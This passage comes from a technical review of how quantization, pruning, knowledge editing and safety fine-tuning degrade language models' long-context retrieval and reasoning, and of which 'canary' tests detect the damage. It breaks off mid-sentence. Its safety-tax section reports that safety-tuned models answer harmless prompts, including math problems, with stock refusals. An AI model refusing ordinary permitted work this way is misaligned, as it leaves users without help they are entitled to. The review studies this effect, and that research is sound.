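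The rest of the network can partly compensate for damage to retrieval heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used short sentences in which the model must retrieve one of two names, and measured the margin between the two names' logits. In Pythia-410M, a small older model, they quantized ten retrieval heads to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution to the margin fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54. One reason is that other heads normally reduce the margin, and they reduce it less when the retrieval heads' signal is weaker.

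Larger models compensated less. When the researchers switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million weights recovered completely, while the one with 12 billion still lost about 0.38. This comparison holds the initial damage equal, so it doesn't contradict findings that quantization often does less initial damage to large models.

### Why length could magnify small errors

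Each additional token competes for attention. In the simplest case, the needle's score is g higher than those of n other tokens, which all have the same score. The needle's weight is then

a = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−g))

If the needle's attention score is 12 higher than every other token's, it gets 95% of the attention among 8,000 tokens and 56% among 128,000. If rounding errors reduce that lead to 11, its share falls by 7 points to 88% in the shorter text and by 24 points to 32% in the longer one. Real texts are less uniform and models use several heads, so this example only shows how length could matter.

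A token's position may add to the problem. Many models encode position by rotating a token's queries and keys through angles that grow with the position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* that the model also rotates the errors in quantized queries and keys. Rotation changes an error's direction, and thus its effect on the score, but doesn't make the error larger. The researchers expect the largest effects at long distances, especially in models whose context has been extended beyond its original length by slowing some of the rotations.

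They measured perplexity on mathematical texts with Llama-2-7B, which normally handles 4,096 tokens, without training it further on long texts.

| Tokens | Stretch setting | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8× | 2.847 | 2.891 | 1.5% |
| 16,384 | 8× | 2.438 | 2.476 | 1.6% |
| 32,768 | 32× | 4.261 | 5.460 | 28% |
| 131,072 | 32× | 5.386 | 8.700 | 62% |

Length made no difference to the relative loss at the milder setting, but at the stronger one the loss more than doubled between 32,768 and 131,072 tokens. Length therefore seems to matter most when the model is working far outside its normal range. In *StrataFlux* (2026), a good 4-bit method raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B at its full context length of 128,000 tokens by only 2%, from 10.32 to 10.51. But perplexity averages over all tokens, and a model can predict many of them from the preceding few sentences,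 so a small increase doesn't rule out a loss of retrieval.

### Quantized models on long texts

The broadest direct test comes from Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* They compared five models (Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion) with versions quantized by five methods. The 9,700 or so examples came from five sources:

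- RULER: 900 English texts with several needles or distractors.
- ONERULER: 7,800 texts in 26 languages, with either one needle or only distractors, in which case the model should say that the answer is missing.
- NoCha: 723 pairs of one true and one false claim about a book.
- FActScore: 100 biographies for the model to write.
- CS4: 150 stories that must meet a list of conditions.

The two 8-bit methods lost no more than about 0.8 percentage points on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and bitsandbytes 6.9. The bitsandbytes loss matters in practice because widely used software uses bitsandbytes as its default 4-bit method.

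Much of the loss was in retrieval. On RULER, all the quantization methods performed about as well as the original models at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the worst 4-bit method lost an average of 23 points across models, while the 8-bit methods stayed within 5 points of the originals. Biographies became only 1.3 to 2.1 points less accurate at 4 bits, so a large loss in retrieval did not mean an equally large loss in writing.

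Llama-3.1-70B with bitsandbytes had the largest loss, 59 points on ONERULER, averaged over texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method. The larger Qwen models generally lost less than the Llama models, even though the researchers had to extend their context windows beyond the default 32,000 tokens, so the extension alone can't explain which models got worse. Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 10.3 points on RULER with GPTQ at 4 bits.

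Losses were usually larger outside English. The three 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, but bitsandbytes lowered them by 14 points in other languages with plenty of training text and by 8.4 in languages with little, such as Swahili and Tamil. Scarce training text therefore does not explain the pattern, and the type of script does not explain it consistently either.

Two retrieval tests could also give conflicting results for the same model. Bitsandbytes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's RULER score by 30.7 points, more than any other method, yet it gave the model its best results on ONERULER.

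### Why other evaluations found little damage

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They quantized Llama-3.1 to 4 bits with a carefully tuned form of GPTQ and averaged RULER scores over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The average fell from 82.8 to 81.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.3 to 82.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

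These averages don't show where the loss occurred. *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?* (2025), by four of the same researchers, breaks the scores down by length. It was published by their employer, Red Hat, which sells software for running such models. The 4-bit models kept more than 99.5% of the original scores up to 64,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the 8-billion-weight model kept only 85% and the 70-billion-weight model 88%. The originals scored below 65 at that length, so the smaller model lost at most about 10 points. Averaged over six lengths, that is about 1.6 points, nearly all of the drop from 82.8 to 81.1. Red Hat cautions that scores at 128,000 tokens are noisy because even the originals do poorly. Still, both models declined there, and Mekala and colleagues also found that losses grow with length.

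The two teams measured different losses even for identical weights. Mekala and colleagues tested the same 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.1-8B as Kurtić and colleagues. Across context lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, it lost 21.2 points on the RULER tasks Mekala and colleagues used, compared with at most about 5 in Red Hat's breakdown. The most likely cause is the choice of tasks, since Mekala and colleagues used only three difficult retrieval tasks, while Red Hat averaged all four kinds of RULER task. Differences in prompts or software may also have contributed.

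The same weights provide the clearest long-text example of hidden damage. They lost 21 points in retrieval, but in Kurtić and colleagues' short tests, their score on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, fell only from 68.3 to 66.9, and their score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 82.8 to 82.9.

Other reassuring results come from much shorter texts. Davidsson and Nugues (2026), in *K-Quantization and its Impact on Output Performance*, report that even 2-bit models usually remain reasonably accurate, but the stories in their long-context test have only about 1,000 words. At that length, the model has few other tokens to confuse with the right one.

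### Pruning and fine-tuning on short texts

Wu and colleagues showed that removing a small part of a model can destroy retrieval without affecting its answers to short questions. However, they chose which attention heads to remove for their role in retrieval, whereas pruning methods try to remove the least useful parts.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three pruning methods on long documents, each at a pruning ratio of 12.5%. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.134 to 0.048 with pruning by weight size and to 0.090 with a form of Wanda. The score did not fall with the third method, which is based on how much attention the model's heads waste on a text's first token. But that method lowered the model's score for summaries of government reports from 0.302 to 0.237. The QASPER scores were low even before pruning, so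 they are weak evidence, but the choice of method clearly matters.

For fine-tuning, the closest evidence concerns retrieval heads rather than test scores. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned for chat or trained further on long texts. The heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between model families. Fine-tuned models seem to use largely the same heads as their base models, but those heads may not work equally well, because the correlation would still be perfect if every head's score fell by a fifth. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on short texts therefore needs to run a long-text test before and after.

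### How difficult the test should be

Finding a single planted fact, or "needle", in a long text is often too easy to reveal damage. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 32,000-token texts after reducing the precision of its cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Accuracy on all four needle tasks stayed at 100%, while accuracy at finding the most common words fell by 10 points, though that drop is uncertain because each task had only 20 texts. In *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026), crude 4-bit rounding of the cache lowered Qwen3-8B's variable-tracking score from 1.00 to 0.23 at 4,000 tokens. Both experiments introduced errors into the same attention process but did not change any weights.

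A harder test isn't always more sensitive. In Mekala and colleagues' RULER results, at least one harder task showed a smaller loss than the easiest of the three tasks under three of the five methods. A test can also be so hard that scores have little room to fall. On NoCha, where guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, the original models averaged about 30%. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models that had to count items in long texts without written reasoning were right only 13 to 29% of the time, and switching off retrieval heads had a weak and inconsistent effect.

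The right text length for a canary test depends on the model. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that as texts grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, RULER scores fell from 97.7 to 89.1 for GPT-4o and from 96.6 to 65.4 for o3-mini, with both models' weights unchanged. A 128,000-token test might therefore work as a canary for GPT-4o but leave too little room for o3-mini's score to fall further.

For quantization, the best-supported canary is retrieving a needle from among similar distractors, in texts close to the longest the original model handles well. Questions that share no wording with the needle should form a separate set, because Gema and colleagues' results suggest that answering them depends on partly different attention heads.

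Such a canary takes far more compute than fifty multiplications. According to *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025), all 13 RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens take about nine hours on one graphics processor. A single task takes less time, but 100 texts of 128,000 tokens still require processing 12.8 million tokens for each version of the model. Running this test is practical before a release, but not after every edit.

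## Knowledge editing and the order in which abilities fail

A company that updates facts in its model to keep up with the news may apply edits one after another for months. It could use a canary skill to decide when to stop, provided that skill fails while most others still work. Whether any skill fails that early depends on what each edit changes in the weights and how those changes accumulate.

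### What one edit writes into a matrix

In the simplified ROME update, every key that overlaps with the edited subject's key k picks up part of the edit. Meng and colleagues' full formula reduces this side effect for common keys:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C summarises how strongly Wikipedia text uses each direction in the space of keys. If text used all directions equally, the formula would reduce to the simplified one. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other key q, the output therefore shifts in the same direction, v − Wk, and only the amount varies:

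shift = (v − Wk) · (uᵀq) / (uᵀk)

Suppose each key has only two numbers, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edited key is (1, 1). Then u is (0.01, 1). The common key (1, 0) picks up 1% of the edit and the rare key (0, 1) picks up 99%, whereas each would pick up 50% under the simplified formula. The weighting thus reduces side effects on keys that are common in Wikipedia text and increases them on rare ones. A skill whose keys seldom occur in that text may get little protection.

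### Why many edits add up

After T edits, the matrix contains T such additions, and each one shifts the output for an unrelated key. If each shift is 1% of the output's normal size and the directions are random, the shifts partly cancel and their sum grows with √T, reaching 10% after 100 edits, compared with 100% if they all point the same way. Each new edit also starts from a model that earlier edits have disturbed, so its key and target value may be slightly off.

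Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured this growth in GPT-2 XL with ROME. The absolute changes of all the weights in the edited matrix added up to 9,079 after one edit, 27,072 after five, 52,245 after ten and 63,248 after fifteen. Fifteen edits thus changed the matrix seven times as much as one, which is between the factor of about four expected from random changes and the factor of fifteen expected from perfectly aligned ones. The share of weights that had changed by more than 17.1% of their original value rose from 10% to 52%.

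### What AlphaEdit's constraint protects

AlphaEdit multiplies every change by a projection matrix P, so that a sample of protected keys K₀ keeps its old values. To build P, it computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those with eigenvalues near zero, which are the directions that the protected keys hardly use. If U holds these eigenvectors as columns, P = UUᵀ. Fang and colleagues then look for the change Δ that minimises

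‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term makes the new keys K₁ retrieve the new values V₁. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the change small, and the third helps preserve what the keys Kₚ from earlier edits retrieve.

Suppose each key has three numbers and the protected keys use only the first two, so their third number is zero. P then sets the first two numbers of any key to zero and leaves the third unchanged. An edit can store a new fact with the key (1, 1, 1) only through its third number. The sum of any number of such edits has no effect on a key such as (2, −1, 0).

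That holds whether or not (2, −1, 0) was in the sample, because the constraint protects directions rather than individual facts. It also protects multiplication, to the extent that multiplication's keys use the same directions as facts from Wikipedia. But all edits have to share the remaining directions, where they can interfere with each other and with any skill that also uses those directions.

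### The first warnings, in 2024

Researchers had mostly judged edits by reliability (whether the model gives the new answer), generalization (whether it still does when the question is reworded) and locality. Gu and colleagues instead tested edited models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits: math word problems from GSM8K, logical inference, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarization, finding names in a text, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They edited GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA models with 7 billion weights each, using ROME, MEMIT, KN (which changes neurons linked to a fact) and MEND (which trains a second network to compute the weight update).

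A single KN edit brought scores close to zero on every task. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downward as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once, scores mostly fell as the batches grew. Gu and colleagues published these scores as curves, which show the trend but not the precise order in which abilities failed.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, meaning that the update fits the new fact more closely than necessary and harms the model's other abilities. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the entries of an update that change a weight most relative to its size and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the top 40% preserved more than 94% of the edits' reliability and generalization and reduced the damage to summarization and question answering. It helped less with judging sentiment, and the experiments did not establish whether RECT would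 still work after more edits.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested models after up to 1,000 edits, and in some cases 10,000. They concluded that most methods preserve general abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

In one of their examples, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second, for a total of 366. Llama-2-7B still solved this after ten ROME or MEMIT edits. After 50 MEMIT edits, it worked out 180 and 126 but left out the first month and answered 306. After 50 ROME edits, it multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9. After 100 ROME edits, it wrote "4. 4. 4." over and over. All the calculations in the wrong MEMIT answer were correct, so a test of arithmetic alone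 might have missed the fault.

### Which tests fell first

Li and colleagues concluded that editing affects all abilities roughly equally, but their figures are less even than that. The table gives retention at the first checkpoint where a model's score on at least one test had clearly fallen, or had begun to fall. BBH contains hard tasks, many of them logic puzzles, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five options. PMET is an editing method related to MEMIT.

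| Model and method | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 50 | 59% | 29% | 71% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 100 | 97% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B chat, MEMIT | 100 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 50 | 62% | 42% | 68% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 100 | 39% | 4% | 14% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B, KN | 10 | 100% | 87% | 99% | 94% |
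| Mistral-7B, PMET | 10 | 100% | 102% | 98% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B instruct, ROME | 50 | 77% | 73% | 83% | 70% |

GSM8K scores fell by the largest proportion in six of the eight rows. One of those six drops could be chance, since the Llama chat model lost only 24 of its 268 correct answers. MEMIT on the Llama base model gives stronger evidence that GSM8K can serve as a canary, because GSM8K fell by almost a third while MMLU barely changed.

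PMET on Mistral is the clearest exception. After ten edits, the model's CommonsenseQA score had fallen by almost half, but its GSM8K score had not dropped. After 20, all four scores were zero, so an engineer relying on GSM8K's word problems would have had no warning.

Other benchmarks also fell before GSM8K under ROME. After 20 edits, Llama-2-7B had lost 1.7 points on MMLU, 1.9 on BBH and 2.9 on CommonsenseQA, while its GSM8K score had risen slightly. By 50 edits, GSM8K had fallen furthest. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even a drop of 1.7 points is unlikely to be chance. GSM8K has 1,319, of which the unedited model solved only 190, so small changes in its score are harder to distinguish from chance.

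A canary test is of little use on a model that scores near zero before editing. GPT-2 XL solved 1.4% of GSM8K before any edits. After 20 PMET edits, it still solved 1.4%, although its BBH score had dropped from 3.8% to 1.2% and its MMLU score from 21% to 11%. After 50 edits, every score was zero.

PMET and MEND seemed harmless, since Llama-2-7B kept nearly all its abilities through 1,000 edits with either method. But Li and colleagues set aside whether the edits succeeded, and an editor that changes almost nothing would also leave every ability intact. Some of the published figures are also doubtful. The chat model's scores after ROME and PMET edits almost match those of the base model, which suggests a mix-up, so its apparent five-point loss on GSM8K after a single ROME edit is probably not real.

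### The argument from weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a small change to a matrix can be a large change in directions where the model's signals are normally very weak.

They collect a layer's output vectors for n texts and find the principal directions u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. The singular value σₖ measures the variation along direction uₖ, and the typical size of the signal there is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by Δh, the part of the shift along uₖ is cₖ = uₖᵀΔh. Dividing it by the typical signal gives the relative change:

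Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

Suppose the signal is typically 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit shifts both by 0.1. The signal changes by 1% in the first direction and by 1,000% in the second. If T edits all push the same way, Rₖ becomes T times as large as it was after one edit.

The argument rests on three assumptions. The first is dimensional collapse, meaning that some directions carry almost no signal. The measurements support this, since in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. The second is that a single edit causes a shift small enough for a linear approximation to work. This mostly holds in the Llama models but fails in some layers of T5, which has a different design. The third is that the principal directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. The strong directions do for a while, but the weak ones, which the argument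 is about, drift almost at once. Ren and colleagues treat the third assumption as an idealisation and expect the real damage to be worse than the formula predicts.

A large Rₖ does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse. After a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit to Llama-3.1-8B, Rₖ exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in most of the layers measured. By this standard nearly every direction is badly distorted, yet models usually work normally after one edit. The figures for AlphaEdit also look almost the same as those for ROME, even though AlphaEdit does the least harm later.

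Some of the measured change may not come from the edits. At layer 30, the average shift was 9.00 for all three methods, although their updates differ. Ren and colleagues also measured how well the 2,000 strongest directions still matched the original ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Under AlphaEdit, the match rose from 0.003 after one edit to 0.940 after two, then fell to 0.002 after four, a reversal that accumulating damage should not produce.

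To connect the theory with behaviour, the researchers calculated rank correlations between the typical Rₖ and four measures of editing success. The fourth measure, portability, is whether consequences of the new fact carry over to related questions. If distortion does harm, the correlations should be negative.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
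| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

All the correlations for ROME are statistically significant, compared with three for MEMIT, one for WISE (which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights) and none for AlphaEdit. The p-values imply that each method had only nine checkpoints. Distortion and failure both increase with the number of edits, so anything else that grows with each edit would correlate with failure just as well. The analysis also measures whether edits succeed, so it does not show that distortion in weak directions harms reasoning.

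The strongest directions may be more informative than the weak ones, which scrambled at once without obvious harm. Under ROME, the strongest directions broke down at about the same time as the model's recall. The match for the top ten directions in layer 30 was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while the share of new facts that Llama-3.1-8B could recall fell from 73% to 43% to 2%. Under AlphaEdit, the match was still 0.96 after the full set of edits, and the model recalled 69% of the facts.

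### A reasoning model after 10 and 100 edits

Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that learned to reason from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The first five tests in the table are mathematics competitions and problem sets. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and MMLU-Pro tests both knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

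| Accuracy (%) | Original | ROME, 10 edits | RECT, 10 edits | AlphaEdit, 10 edits | AlphaEdit, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.4 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| AMC | 68.7 | 66.6 | 33.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| MATH-500 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.5 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 53.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 28.8 | 18.7 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
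| ARC-Challenge | 87.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.1 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 45.8 |

After ten edits, the average mathematics score had fallen by 2.74 points with ROME and 8.37 with RECT. After 100 edits, both methods had reduced every test score to within a tenth of a point of zero. MEND had done so after ten edits.

RECT's figure of 8.37 probably overstates the damage. Most of it comes from AMC, where the published score of 33.02 matches RECT's score on AIME 2024 and may be a misprint. Without AMC, the average loss is 1.6 points for RECT and 2.9 for ROME. RECT would then have reduced the early damage, as its designers intended, but did not prevent the collapse.

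After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model's average mathematics score fell by only 0.35 points, and its scores on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro hardly changed. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell by four points, but that is eight of 198 questions and could be chance. These results fit the idea that AlphaEdit's constraint protects directions that many skills share.

AlphaEdit's protection is limited: in a separate check, 21% of answers to unrelated questions stayed word-for-word the same after one edit, and 1.3% did after the full sequence. Its results also depend heavily on the model and on λ. After a full sequence of edits, Llama-3.1-8B recalled 67% of its new facts with λ at 10 and 37% with λ at 1. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B recalled almost nothing at either setting.

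A simpler method avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. It stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the new answer 84% of the time after the full set of updates, compared with 69% for AlphaEdit. It also did far better on questions that built on the new facts, but each query took about twice as long.

### Does reasoning fail before knowledge?

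The early losses under ROME do not show that order. The model lost an average of 2.7 points in mathematics, 2.8 on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 on ARC-Challenge. As a share of the original score, the loss was slightly larger on MMLU-Pro than in mathematics. MMLU-Pro also provides the most reliable evidence of damage because it has over 12,000 questions, whereas each AIME has only 30.

Difficulty explains the pattern somewhat better. Scores fell by the largest proportions on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, and barely fell on MATH-500, where the model was already strong. AIME 2025 doesn't fit, because the original model scored lowest on it but the score fell by less than a point. The GPQA result is also hard to interpret, because the original model scored only four points above random guessing and the ROME-edited model scored six points below it. A model that had only lost its scientific knowledge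 would still guess right a quarter of the time, so some of the edited model's answers were probably unusable.

Li and colleagues' results differ by editing method. If BBH counts as a test of reasoning, then reasoning outlasted knowledge under ROME, because all three models in the table kept a larger share of their BBH score than of their MMLU score. The order reversed for Mistral-7B under MEMIT, where it kept 14% of its BBH score and 39% of its MMLU score. GSM8K scores usually fell furthest under both methods, so word problems may be fragile for reasons that don't apply to reasoning in general, such as the number of steps in a written solution.

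Once a model has collapsed, its scores can't show the order in which its abilities failed. Li and colleagues made their models write out answers even to multiple-choice questions, and Ren and colleagues report an ARC score of zero, which is 25 points below guessing. A model that writes "4. 4. 4." fails every subject at once, so its zero in mathematics isn't evidence of damage specific to mathematics. Perplexity can reveal that kind of breakdown without any test of skills.

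A canary is therefore useful only in the short period between the first losses and the collapse. With ROME, Llama-2-7B was close to normal after 20 edits, badly damaged after 50 and useless after 100, so a check every 100 edits would come too late. With MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B still recalled 71% of its new facts after 500 edits and none after 1,000, but no one measured what happened in between.

Recall of the edited facts could serve as an alternative to canary skills as a warning of damage. In Ren and colleagues' tests of ROME on Llama-3.1-8B, recall of the new facts had dropped to 43% after 20 edits. After the same number of edits, Llama-2-7B's scores on Li and colleagues' general tests had barely changed. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and sets of facts differ, but an engineer already has the questions about the edited facts and can ask them again with little effort.

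### Edits that break the format of written reasoning

Reasoning models can fail in a way that skill scores don't measure. Vision-R1, which answers questions about images, writes its reasoning between one pair of markers and then its answer between another. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the edited model still followed this format, and how often its output was garbled or stuck in a loop.

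| Method | How it stores the new fact | Valid format | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | In the original weights | 0% | 27.5% |
| LoRA | In a small set of added weights | 0% | 18.5% |
| WISE | In a separate copy of some weights | 0% | 68.0% |
| GRACE | In a lookup table of internal vectors | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| LiveEdit | In small added modules | 53.9% | 1.5% |
| IKE | In the prompt | 85.5% | 0% |

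IKE changes no weights, so its 85.5% is a rough baseline. After fine-tuning or LoRA, the format disappeared completely, although most of the output was still readable. Huang and colleagues think the format disappears because the model's original training rewarded it strongly, which tied it closely to internal signals that the edits disturb.

The usual measure of success did not detect the problem. The model is given the words of the desired answer and only has to predict each one, so it never has to write out its reasoning. All methods scored close to 100% on this measure. The researchers then let the model write freely and counted an answer as successful only if it was right and the written reasoning relied on the new fact. When images contradicted the edit, WISE scored 99 points lower on this measure than on the usual one.

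Some of that gap comes from failed updates rather than damage. Sometimes the model's output kept its format and included reasoning about the new fact, but rejected it because of what the image showed. Ren and colleagues saw the same with text. They had edited their DeepSeek model to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. Its output began with "Dagobert?", then reasoned away from that answer and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king. Losing the format, by contrast, affects every question the model answers.

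A program can check for the markers in any output the model produces, so this test takes even less work than running fifty multiplications. It also helps in interpreting other canaries, because a scoring program that looks for the answer between the markers and finds none will record a wrong answer even when the sum is right. The table does not include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so it is unknown whether their edits break the format before they harm arithmetic.

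## Safety tuning and other fine-tuning

Like edits that break a model's answer format, safety tuning can lower an arithmetic score without harming the model's ability to do arithmetic, because its purpose is to change how the model responds. A safety-tuned model may get a problem wrong because it calculates worse, refuses to answer, or no longer writes out its working.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this cost in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked solutions to reason at length. They then fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every question comes with the same short reasoning and a refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, the reasoning before the answer is long and varied.

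| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before it learned to reason at length | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight processors and left the model worse on all three tests than the Qwen model it came from. The model lost the most points on MATH-500 and the largest share of its score on AIME, though the share it lost on GPQA was about as large after subtracting the points expected from guessing. Training on SafeChain lowered the scores less but left the model less safe than DirectRefusal did. With SafeChain, the model solved three fewer AIME problems, which could be chance, while it lost 21 of its 458 right answers on MATH-500.

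Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one model, LIMO, by eight points without making it safer. The other model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, lost only one point. Because SafeChain's text also came from a DeepSeek model, the researchers suspected that training on familiar text does less damage.

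### How refusals can affect mathematics

Training on the refusals changes matrices that the model also uses for mathematics, even though the refusals contain no mathematics. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes the reverse effect, in which models became less safe after training on harmless mathematics and code. Switching off the neurons used for both reasoning and safety made both worse.

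The length of the reasoning in the training data may also matter. DirectRefusal pairs every prompt with only a few words of reasoning, and it includes no harmless prompts that would show the model when to reason at length. The model may then write one line for a contest problem that needs a page of working. This would explain why s1.1-32B's AIME score fell back to about Qwen's level, but its MATH-500 score fell to 16 points below Qwen's, so something else probably went wrong too.

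A third explanation is that the training text is unfamiliar to the model. For each token in that text, fine-tuning pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. The push is about ten times larger for a token at 1% than for one at 90%, so text that the model would hardly ever write moves the weights much more. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because fitting their style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

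Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this explanation on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Before training, they asked the model to rewrite each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They kept the original text if the new version was longer than 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. The last column of the table gives the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful prompts.

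| Accuracy (%) | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 98.4 |
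| STAR-1, reworded | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 98.1 |

Accuracy fell furthest on MATH-500 in all three datasets, and rewording recovered much of the loss for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT. The benefit grew with the share of examples that were reworded. With 600 training examples, accuracy was 29.0% when none were reworded and 66.4% when all were. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell to 16.4% as the number of original examples grew to 600. Both experiments seem to include a condition with 600 original examples, so the gap between 29.0% and 16.4% suggests that single runs vary a lot.

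Part of the benefit of rewording could also come from variety and length, since it replaces one fixed piece of reasoning with hundreds of different ones that are probably longer. STAR-1's reasoning was already more elaborate, and rewording raised its average by only 3.4 points, compared with 30.2 for DirectRefusal.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A fall from 81% to 10% on MATH-500 looks like a model that has forgotten mathematics. Several details in Xie and colleagues' results suggest that much of the change was in behaviour:

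- After R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Most of that test's questions have ten options, so guessing would score at least 10%. Many answers must have been missing or unusable.
- When the researchers trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, it lost 36 points on GSM8K's grade-school problems and only 18 on the harder MATH-500. A model that had lost mathematical ability should fail the harder problems first.
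- The tuned models often answered harmless prompts with stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". The researchers use this habit to explain why the models' MATH-500 answers resembled the original's so little, which implies that refusals turned up there too.

The same 32-billion-weight experiment also shows that the size of the tax is uncertain. Huang and colleagues had used the same model, dataset, learning rate and number of passes. The two teams' GPQA scores after training were almost identical, but the MATH-500 score was 74.4% in one study and 48.8% in the other. Differences in how the teams collected and scored the answers could produce this gap.

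An engineer whose canary has fallen can separate the two causes in four steps:

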